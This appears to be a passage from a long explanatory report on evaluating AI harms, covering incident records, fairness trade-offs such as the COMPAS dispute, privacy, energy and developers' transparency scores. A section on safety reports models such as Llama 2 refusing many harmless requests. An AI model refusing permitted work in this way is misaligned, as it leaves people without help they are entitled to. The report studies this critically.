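5. Further details: the sector is recruitment. If a recruiter must approve every rejection, there is a "human in the loop". If recruiters never open the applications that the model turns down, as is likely with 2,404 applications per position, there isn't.

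The result is an AI harm involving differential treatment, with a possible financial loss and no severity grade. The label "issue" understates what probably happened, since some of the 11,513 extra recommendations would very likely have led to jobs.

### Who gets into the record

The AI Incident Database contained more than 540 incidents in June 2023, drawn from over 2,500 reports. In 2024, AIAAIC, the public repository that Abercrombie and colleagues used for their taxonomy, had more than 1,500. The totals differ partly because the collections have different rules for what to count. A hospital formula that underestimated Black patients' risk of kidney disease probably affected tens of thousands of people, but CSET's rules exclude it because it was a fixed equation.

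CSET's coders track harmful content, differential treatment and violations of rights partly because these appeared relatively often in the AI Incident Database. Their frequency also reflects what journalists write about. In March 2023, more than 99 per cent of the database's reports were in English, so harms reported only in other languages were unlikely to appear.

Many harms never appear in news reports. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to admit problems that could expose them to lawsuits, and that the public often fails to report harm. Rejected job applicants may not know that anything went wrong. No single applicant could have detected the pattern at pymetrics, which researchers found only by comparing thousands of decisions. Official complaints aren't a reliable substitute for news reports. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints to DCWP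 under Local Law 144 at the time of publication, but a hotline that misroutes three calls in four would produce a low count even if many employers broke the law.

Incident records are least suited to slow, diffuse harms. Emissions from billions of chatbot prompts add to warming, but the resulting harm has no specific date or victim. Even if a data centre's demand for water lowered the water in a nearby town's wells, the harm could fail CSET's test because the AI system's behaviour did not cause it. AIAAIC's broader approach includes the strain that data centres put on local water and energy supplies.

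### Why more incidents need not mean more risk

Hoffmann and Frase found a steep rise in both collections. Three things determine such a count:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Only the second is a measure of risk. The figures below are invented, but each of the last four rows gives twice as many incidents as the first:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
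|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 2 | 5% | 100 |
| More use | 2 billion | 2 | 5% | 200 |
| Better reporting | 1 billion | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Greater risk | 1 billion | 4 | 5% | 200 |
| Much more use, lower risk | 4 billion | 1 | 5% | 200 |

In the last row, the risk per use has halved, yet the count has doubled. Total harm has doubled too, from 2,000 cases to 4,000, so a rising count can still matter to a government deciding how much to spend on helping victims. A new legal duty to report incidents would also raise the count without making any system more dangerous. A steady count can be equally misleading if journalists lose interest while the risk grows.

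To turn a count into a rate, somebody has to divide it by the number of times people used the system, or by another measure of exposure. Road safety researchers, for example, divide crashes by miles driven. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI as a whole, and a single total would mean little, because asking a chatbot for a recipe and letting software drive a car carry very different risks. A useful incident rate would cover one type of system and one type of harm. It would require:

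- a definition of the harm that stays the same from year to year
- a count of uses over the same period and in the same places as the incidents
- an estimate of how many harms go unrecorded, for example from surveying a random sample of users
- the date of each harm as well as the date of the report, since the pymetrics case would otherwise add to the total for 2026 rather than to those for 2018 to 2022

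Companies often already know how many times a system has been used. The pymetrics records contain 4.2 million applications, which is enough to calculate rejections per thousand for each group. But the records can't be used to calculate the rate of wrongful rejections, because they don't show which rejected applicants were suitable.

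## Where the criteria overlap and conflict

Some faults belong to more than one of the six categories. If a chatbot has memorised a private person's address and repeats it to a stranger, that is a data fault, because the developer copied the text without permission, and a privacy fault, because the stranger now knows where the person lives. If a model gives worse medical answers in Swahili than in English, that is a fairness fault and also a safety fault, because somebody may act on a wrong answer.

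The borders between criteria vary from one scheme to another. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, which Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector*. One requirement covers both privacy and data governance, so an evaluator following the guidelines would record the memorised address once. Accuracy comes under "technical robustness and safety" and discrimination comes under a separate requirement, so the evaluator would still record the Swahili answers twice.

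Double counting matters when an evaluator adds up the scores. Suppose each serious fault loses the developer 10 points in every category it falls under. A model that reveals someone's address loses 20 points if the fault counts under both data and privacy, while a data centre that dries up a town's wells loses 10, although nobody decided that revealing the address was twice as bad. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping a single list of faults, showing each one under every relevant category, and deducting for it once. Two deductions make sense only if there are two harms, for example if a model copies a memoir, reducing the author's sales, and the copied text also reveals her sister's address.

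Overlap can also be useful, because one change may improve two scores. In the earlier illustration, a model answered 90 per cent of medical questions correctly in English and 72 per cent in Swahili. Raising the Swahili figure to 90 would improve both fairness and safety. Lowering the English figure to 72 would also close the gap, but it would give patients more wrong answers and help no one. A criterion that limits the gap therefore needs to be paired with one that sets a minimum accuracy for every group.

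Better drafting removes that conflict, but others are harder to resolve. Some are mathematically proven, so no system can avoid them while the proof's assumptions hold. The rest are patterns that researchers have observed in particular systems, and a better method might remove them.

### Equal reliability, unequal errors

The best-known proof concerns tools that label people as high or low risk. Four quantities describe how such a tool performs for one group:

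- p, the base rate: the share of the group who go on to do what the tool predicts, such as reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low risk
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool labelled high risk

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out that these four are tied together:

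FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The tool correctly labels p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share of the group wrongly labeled high risk by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Now take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

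| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People in the first group who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk as those in the second. The designer can replace this inequality with another. The tool could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 5 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.8, but it would then miss 80 per cent of that group's reoffenders. If both groups had false positive and false negative rates of 20 per cent, a high-risk label would be right 80 per cent of the time in the first group and 50 per cent in the second.

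### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) tested it for racial bias by matching scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of new arrests over two years. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been given a medium or high score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups.

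Both sides were right about the numbers, which come from the same tables:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

Chouldechova's formula reproduces the last row: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants, and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. She calls the difference in error rates a direct consequence of using an equally reliable score on groups with different base rates. This explains why the rates differ, but only partly explains by how much. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the base rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged a much larger share of Black reoffenders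 than white ones at this cut-off.

Raising the cut-off does not remove the racial disparity in errors. When ProPublica counted only the top scores as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built the dataset, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it does not resolve the dispute. A more serious problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score can look equally reliable across racial groups while repeating that bias.

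Choosing a cut-off cannot settle which error rate should take priority, but a court can reduce the harm by changing the consequences of a label. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label brings a longer penalty, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in error rates. If the label added 12 months in custody, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. If it added one month, the difference would be about six days. If it led instead to help with housing or addiction, the people harmed would be those wrongly labelled low risk, who would miss out on that help.

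### How much room the proofs leave

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of labels. Unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, a score cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Even meeting all three approximately requires data close to one of those exceptions.

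Other researchers find the conflict milder in practice. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that a large set of models can meet supposedly incompatible criteria if those criteria are relaxed slightly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets with similar results.

The two positions are compatible once evaluators set a tolerance for differences in false positive rates. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the tool in the example above fails, because its rates differ by 15. If the base rates were 50 and 45 per cent instead of 50 and 20, the false positive rates would be 20 and 16.4 per cent, and the tool would pass. It would also pass with the original base rates if it were much more accurate. A PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, for example, give false positive rates of 5 and 1.25 per cent. One rate is still four times the other,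 though, so the tool would fail a criterion based on ratios while passing one based on differences.

Greater accuracy helps for a general reason. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive this equation:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group shares

Miscalibration measures how much the meaning of a score differs between the two groups, and imbalance measures how much scores differ among equally suitable people. Both are weighted sums. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 or 0. The last term is one group's share of the suitable people minus its share of the unsuitable people.

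The hiring tool from earlier, which scored everyone 0.8 or 0.2, has a mean squared error of 0.16. Group B made up 57 per cent of the suitable applicants and 45 per cent of the unsuitable ones, so the total comes to about 0.0195. The tool is calibrated in both groups, so all of this total comes from imbalance. Suitable applicants scored 0.68 on average in group B and 0.58 in group A. Halving the squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only swap one kind of unfairness for another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on standard datasets mostly showed such swaps. However, their equation adds positive and negative differences, so a small total can also mean that two large unfair differences cancel out.

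A designer can also apply the criteria at different stages, by calibrating the scores and then equalising error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that does this. It removes the conflict Kleinberg and colleagues identified, but Chouldechova's still applies to the decisions, which will be less reliable for one group. The 2026 paper also proves that if people change their behaviour in response to the rule, so that base rates are no longer fixed, some rules achieve equal error rates and equal PPVs together. That might apply to tax audits, where people know the rule and can decide whether to comply, but it is harder to imagine for a medical diagnosis.

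A tool could pass every fairness test on a list and still fail the next one. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify fairness if the two groups' data differ at all, even when base rates are equal. For example, an employer's tool might select men and women at the same rate, with equal error rates, yet choose mostly young women and older men. Adding age to the checklist would fix that but leave some other difference. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it treats every statistical difference as a possible unfairness, including differences that nobody would mind. The worst remaining difference also shrinks as evaluators add well-chosen criteria.

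### Privacy against equal error rates

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, reported that it can rule out exactly equal error rates, even for a developer who knows everything about the population. The result depends on four assumptions:

- Privacy is "pure", meaning that the small allowance δ in the definition is zero.
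- Fairness is exact.
- The training procedure must produce a fair model every time, whatever data it receives.
- The model must be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof, because the model that was supposed to be unfair met the fairness criterion. Agarwal then proved a stronger version that also covers approximate fairness. Under pure differential privacy, a model that could result from one dataset must have some chance of resulting from any dataset that differs slightly. A chain of small changes connects every dataset to every other, so the same model could result from all of them. If the procedure guarantees fairness, that model has to be fair on every possible dataset. But if the model accepts some people and rejects others, it is unfair on a dataset made up almost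 entirely of suitable people from group A whom it rejects and unsuitable people from group B whom it accepts. Only a model that treats everybody identically is fair on every dataset.

Accepting approximate fairness therefore doesn't resolve the conflict by itself, but relaxing the other assumptions can. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) objects that developers rarely use pure differential privacy. With even a tiny δ, a model can have a very small chance of resulting from one dataset and none from the next, which breaks the chain in the proof. Cummings and colleagues themselves describe an efficient method that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues presented two more in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*. The simpler one must use each person's group when it makes a decision, which US law may treat as discrimination. The proof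 therefore rules out a guarantee of approximate fairness in every training run, but a developer could still meet a regulator's demand for it in 99 of 100 runs.

Privacy may not even be the main obstacle. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, found populations in which equal treatment of suitable people rules out useful accuracy with no privacy requirement at all. One of their examples, scaled up to 800 job applicants, looks like this:

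| | Weaker record | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 applicants, 135 suitable | 100 applicants, 75 suitable |
| Group B | 200 applicants, 150 suitable | 200 applicants, 160 suitable |

Accepting everybody gives 520 correct decisions. Rejecting only group A's weaker applicants gives 550, but it accepts only 36 per cent of the suitable people in group A, compared with all of those in group B. If suitable people in both groups must have the same chance of being accepted, no rule gives more than 520 correct decisions. Better information about the applicants could raise that limit, since accuracy and equal chances conflict here only because the records contain so little information about who is suitable.

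Privacy and fairness support each other under another definition of fairness, individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar results. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) explains that individual fairness generalises differential privacy. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) also identifies cases where privacy and perfect group fairness are compatible when choosing people from a pool.

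### Small groups in private and compressed models

The conflict between privacy and fairness observed in practice has a more ordinary cause than the proved one. A model has few examples of a small group to learn from, and the noise that private training adds can easily obscure them.

Agarwal cites a 2019 study in which DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, reduced accuracy much more for under-represented classes than for others. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, compared it with PATE, which trains many models on separate parts of the data, has them vote on each answer and adds noise to the vote count. PATE also reduced accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, but far less severely. The size of the conflict between privacy and fairness thus depends on the method, which is a reason to test each private model group by group instead of assuming that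 privacy always harms fairness to the same degree.

Published statistics have the same problem. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) cites a finding that the differential privacy method adopted for the 2020 US census lowered the population figures for Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34 per cent. An error of 50 people hardly affects a city's figures but can halve a village's recorded population. The noise this method adds should by itself raise about as many counts as it lowers, so other processing steps probably contributed to the fall.

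Compression also sets energy against fairness. Developers compress a model by deleting some of its parameters or storing them less precisely, which usually reduces the energy needed to run it. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker et al., 2020) found that compression barely changed the overall accuracy of image classifiers but caused disproportionately many errors on under-represented features. An overall score easily hides such errors, because a 10-point fall in accuracy for a group that makes up 5 per cent of the test items lowers the score by only half a point. The experiment predates today's language models, so it is a reason to check them and not an estimate of how they behave. Developers could detect the damage by testing each group before and after compression, and could then compress less or retrain on more examples from the affected groups.

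### Safety and the refusal of harmless requests

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, because the two often contain the same words. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, tests for this with questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, released the same year, refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions outright. Models now score close to the maximum on XSTest, so at least the crude form of the problem was fixable.

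The remaining conflict depends largely on the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 95 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so 91 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. The same model would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If stricter training raised the two refusal rates to 99 and 3 per cent, the model would refuse four more harmful requests and about 2,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about nerve agents but unreasonable for questions about insults, where the potential harm is much smaller.

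A model that interprets requests more accurately can improve both rates, so engineering can address most of this conflict, but not all of it. A nurse and a person planning an overdose may ask about the lethal dose of a drug in identical words, and a model given only those words has to treat them alike. Developers can offer verified professionals a less restricted service, which removes the conflict for people who can prove who they are. They can also have the model give safety information without the figure, so that everybody gets part of an answer.

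### Accuracy and energy in thirteen languages

In *Energy-Aware Multilingual Evaluation of Large Language Models*, De Zarzà, Liz and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and energy together. They tested five small open models on 79 reasoning problems in 13 languages, for 65 combinations of model and language. Each model answered every problem three times on the same type of chip, and its score was the share of problems it got fully right.

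One combination dominates another if it uses no more energy and scores no lower, and does strictly better on at least one of the two. A combination that nothing dominates is Pareto-optimal, and all such combinations together form the Pareto frontier. Only four of the 65 are on it:

| Model and language | Wh per 1,000 questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Portuguese | 84.8 | 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B, Spanish | 129.4 | 0.355 |
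| Mistral-7B, English | 146.7 | 0.408 |
| Phi-4-mini, Portuguese | 243.5 | 0.579 |

Moving down the table, each more accurate combination uses more energy. This conflict disappears away from the frontier, where another combination is always at least as good on both measures. For example, Qwen2-7B used 465 Wh on average and scored 0.467, so Phi-4-mini in Portuguese beats it on both. Across all 65 combinations, energy and accuracy had almost no correlation (0.109, not statistically significant). Someone who assumes that a more accurate model must use more electricity may be accepting a trade-off that does not exist.

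However, an option on the frontier is not necessarily a good choice. Mistral-7B used 53 per cent more energy in Spanish than in Portuguese for a gain of 0.001, which is less than a tenth of one problem. The test had only 79 problems, so a different set could easily put Portuguese ahead. The models are also small and fairly old, and the test handled one request at a time, which overstates the energy use of a busy service.

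The bigger problem is that most people cannot choose their language to suit a frontier. A Basque speaker needs a frontier drawn from the five Basque results, and it might well include a model that Portuguese results push off the overall frontier. De Zarzà and colleagues suggest using languages such as Portuguese or Spanish for a system's internal processing to save energy. Their own averages offer little support for this, because the five Romance languages used about 2 per cent less energy than English and all of them scored lower. The averages do show an overlap between energy and fairness, since questions in Arabic took 7 per cent more energy than questions in English and scored 0.331 instead of 0.509.

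A frontier based on tests holds only until somebody builds a better model, while a proven one limits every system that meets the proof's assumptions. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a frontier between fairness and predictive power. When base rates differ between groups, a developer who removes all information about group membership from the features, both overall and among people with the same outcome, is left with features that cannot predict the outcome. Partial removal leaves some predictive power, and their frontier gives the maximum at each level of fairness. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes a three-way frontier between privacy, fairness and usefulness, on which improving one means giving up some of another.

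### When the evaluation itself does harm

Checking one criterion can also mean violating another. To compare how a system treats different groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to them, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, list this need among the conflicts between fairness and privacy. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* argues that refusing to collect this information supports discrimination in the mortgage industry. The EU's AI Act contains a limited exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias.

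One remedy is for a third party to hold the group data and give the auditor only counts, with noise added for differential privacy. At an ε of 1, the usual method changes each count by about one person on average. For the hiring tool, with 100 applicants in each group, the ratio of 0.6 would typically come out between 0.57 and 0.63, which makes no practical difference. But in New York City's worked example, with only 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, one extra selection lifted the ratio over the four-fifths threshold. The remedy therefore nearly removes the conflict for large groups but not for small ones. Someone still has to collect the data, and many people will decline to give it. Only 40 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics audit had stated their race.

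Monitoring for misuse raises the same problem on a larger scale. To catch people planning attacks, a developer has to examine conversations that are nearly all innocent. Software can scan them first so that staff read only the ones it flags, but harmful conversations are as rare as harmful requests, so most flagged conversations will still be innocent. Deleting unflagged conversations quickly and restricting who may read the others reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it. Running the model on the user's own computer keeps conversations from the developer, but also prevents the developer from monitoring them for misuse.

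Disclosure helps the public hold a developer to account, but it can also help attackers. A published list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards gives regulators evidence, but anyone else can use it to bypass those safeguards. Gursoy and Kakadiaris distinguish direct transparency, to the public, from indirect transparency, to auditors. A developer could publish how often attacks succeed and show the working prompts only to auditors, which removes most of the conflict if the public has reason to trust the auditors. If the developer can fix a flaw, waiting to publish the details until it is fixed removes almost all of the conflict. Delay helps little when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, because the details remain just as dangerous.

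## Scoring what developers disclose

Two large projects have scored how much AI developers disclose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades how much detail developers give about each kind of harm. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other US universities, counts how many of 100 items a company discloses.

### Grading 186 launch reports

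Reuel and colleagues collected the technical reports, model cards (short documents describing a model), blog posts and press releases that developers published when they released a model. They treated everything from one launch as a single report, which gave them 186 reports. They also found 248 sources published after launch. Outsiders wrote 211 of these. Developers wrote the other 37, of which 17 covered only their own models and 20 also covered other companies' models.

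Sixteen volunteers scored the material from 0 to 3 in the seven categories of Solaiman's guide. For bias and for energy, the levels look like this:

| Score | Bias | Energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a generic remark | Nothing |
| 1 | "Our model can exhibit bias" | Chip type and running time, from which a reader could estimate energy use |
| 2 | A score on a named benchmark, with little about how the developer ran it | Total emissions, with no explanation of the calculation |
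| 3 | The same score, with the test procedure and its limitations | The same total, with the method and what it covers |

Two people independently scored 390 of the items. They agreed exactly on 85 per cent and to within one point on 96 per cent, so the grades are fairly repeatable.

| Category | Launch reports scoring above 0 | Ratings of outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
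| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

A paper that tests ten models can account for ten of the outside ratings. Labour is the least reported category. Only 15 of the 186 launch reports (8.06 per cent) scored anything for it, and outsiders provided no information on it because they can't see labour conditions in a finished model.

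### Are outsiders really more thorough?

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, but much of the gap comes from how the team collected the two sets of documents.

Every launch report received seven scores, with a zero for each category it left out. The team found outside papers by searching for evaluations in each category, so a paper about bias received a score for bias and no zeros for the other six. If a developer and a university each published level 2 results on bias and privacy, the developer would average 0.57 and the university would average 2. The team also accepted only peer-reviewed outside papers. Reviewers expect authors to explain their methods, and a result needs that explanation to score a 3 instead of a 2.

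The 0.77 includes results that developers released after launch. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the average for launch reports alone at about 0.56, or about 1.7 without the zeros. More than half of the gap between launch reports and outside evaluations therefore comes from categories that developers skipped, and the remainder comes from less detailed reporting in the categories they covered. The peer-review rule probably explains part of that remainder.

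Skipping a category is still a failing, because a buyer who reads the launch report learns nothing about it. But the comparison doesn't show that outsiders cover the typical model well. They rated Google's 15 models 242 times, but the three models from the Chinese company iFLYTEK only three times. Reuel and colleagues write that developers do worse than outsiders in all seven categories, but their data support this for only six, because there are no outside ratings for labour.

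Outside evaluations are not always independent either. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their most advanced systems. Developers did 68 per cent of them internally, and some outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

### What developers stopped reporting

Environmental reporting has fallen sharply. Reuel and colleagues say the decline began after the third quarter of 2023, but their quarterly averages suggest it began earlier. Launch reports averaged about 1.7 for environmental costs in 2022, 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. A developer gets a 1 just for naming its chips and saying how long they ran, so by 2025 most weren't publishing even that.

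Bias reporting fell less, from about 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025, then rose to 1.1 in the last quarter studied.

New companies that publish little could lower these averages by themselves, but some existing developers also began to disclose less. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release, and the team found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Some of the apparent decline may also be due to late reporting. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared roughly six to eighteen months after the models did, when many customers had already chosen a model.

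### One hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the company as well as its model. It has 34 indicators for the resources that go into a model, 30 for the model and its release, and 36 for what happens once people use it. To meet one indicator, a company must disclose how it pays the workers behind its five largest sources of human-made data, where they live and what protections they have. Three others cover the energy used, carbon emitted and water used in the final training run. Each indicator is worth one point, with no half points.

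The scoring took most of a year:

1. The team asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators for their flagship model. Seven agreed, and had four to six weeks to do it.
2. The team wrote reports for six more companies from public documents, with help from an AI agent. The agent found material that people had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on about eight.
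3. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company saw its scores and had a week to send a first response. It could correct a mistake, clarify an answer or disclose something new. These exchanges raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report |
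|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
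| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team |

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. This is partly because a company can include unpublished information, such as an organisation chart, that the index team could not have found. The companies that took part may also be more open in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable model weights or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is proportionally smaller, which suggests that a low total partly reflects a refusal to submit a report.

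### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 40.69 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a fall in transparency but acknowledges that the criteria changed. The true fall is probably much smaller than 17 points.

One reason is that the set of companies changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and the company that had scored 85 in 2024 was no longer included. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points. Among those nine, the scores of IBM and Writer rose sharply, while those of Meta and Mistral fell sharply.

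The questions changed too. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, in which ten developers averaged 37. For 2025 the team kept nine of them unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Harder questions could account for all of the remaining fall.

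Companies that stopped answering questions they had previously answered are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used and carbon emitted in training. Neither disclosed this information in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The December 2025 edition is the latest listed on the index's page.

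### Why developers stay silent

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on AI evaluation about why so much goes unreported. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. The team recruited them through its own contacts and those of the interviewees, so the interviews can suggest motives but can't show how common each one is.

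Several interviewees mentioned limited resources. One said that designing a new evaluation framework was incredibly time-consuming, and another said that non-profits lack the staff. Limited resources are a believable explanation for a small laboratory, but they explain little about Google or OpenAI. Academic developers, who have less money, averaged 0.77 on their launch reports, compared with 0.56 for industry, although only eight of the reports were academic.

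A lack of methods justifies non-disclosure more in some categories than in others. Interviewees said that most of the seven categories lack meaningful tests. A developer that rents its computing may also be unable to work out its emissions, because some providers won't give the postcode of the data centre. Google doesn't have this problem because it owns its data centres. Reporting what labellers earn per hour requires no new methods, and there are standards for judging their working conditions, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute.

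Reputation affects what companies test as well as what they publish. An interviewee from one company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. Another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". But fear of embarrassment seems to encourage companies to evaluate sensitive content, the category with the most evaluations, because any user can post a screenshot of an offensive reply but can't as easily expose what moderators are paid.

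Companies give other reasons in their answers to the index. Anthropic repeated the same sentence about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google was more specific, arguing that the amount of computing used in training, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reverse-engineer its approach. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

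They also conclude that developers who don't disclose are largely choosing not to, since IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM's example doesn't fully answer Google, though. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and the recipe for a model of that size is probably worth far less to a rival than Gemini's. IBM also sells to businesses, which may demand assurances about training data before they buy. The trade-secret argument is harder to accept for labour conditions, because disclosing them reveals nothing about a model's design.

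Without a legal duty, any of these reasons can prevail. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The EU now requires a public summary of training content, and Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise scores in later editions.

Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*, reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions. A California law, SB 253, was due to require this from November for companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. Its first stage covers emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it uses. A developer that rents data centres may be able to classify much of their emissions as its suppliers'. A company-wide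 total also won't show how much energy any one model used.

### What a disclosure score is worth

The strongest argument for these scores is that they show exactly what developers have not disclosed. Ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water used in training. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a good result is due to test questions being in the training data. A journalist or legislator can use such a list without access to the models.

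Scoring has also led companies to disclose new information. In 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. Stanford HAI notes that IBM alone described its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it, and gave outsiders access to the data, which they could use to look for the harms themselves.

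Full disclosure doesn't reduce the harm, though. Meta reported an estimated 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions from training Llama 4, and it would have been just as transparent if the figure had been ten times as high. It reported no market-based emissions because of its clean-energy purchases.

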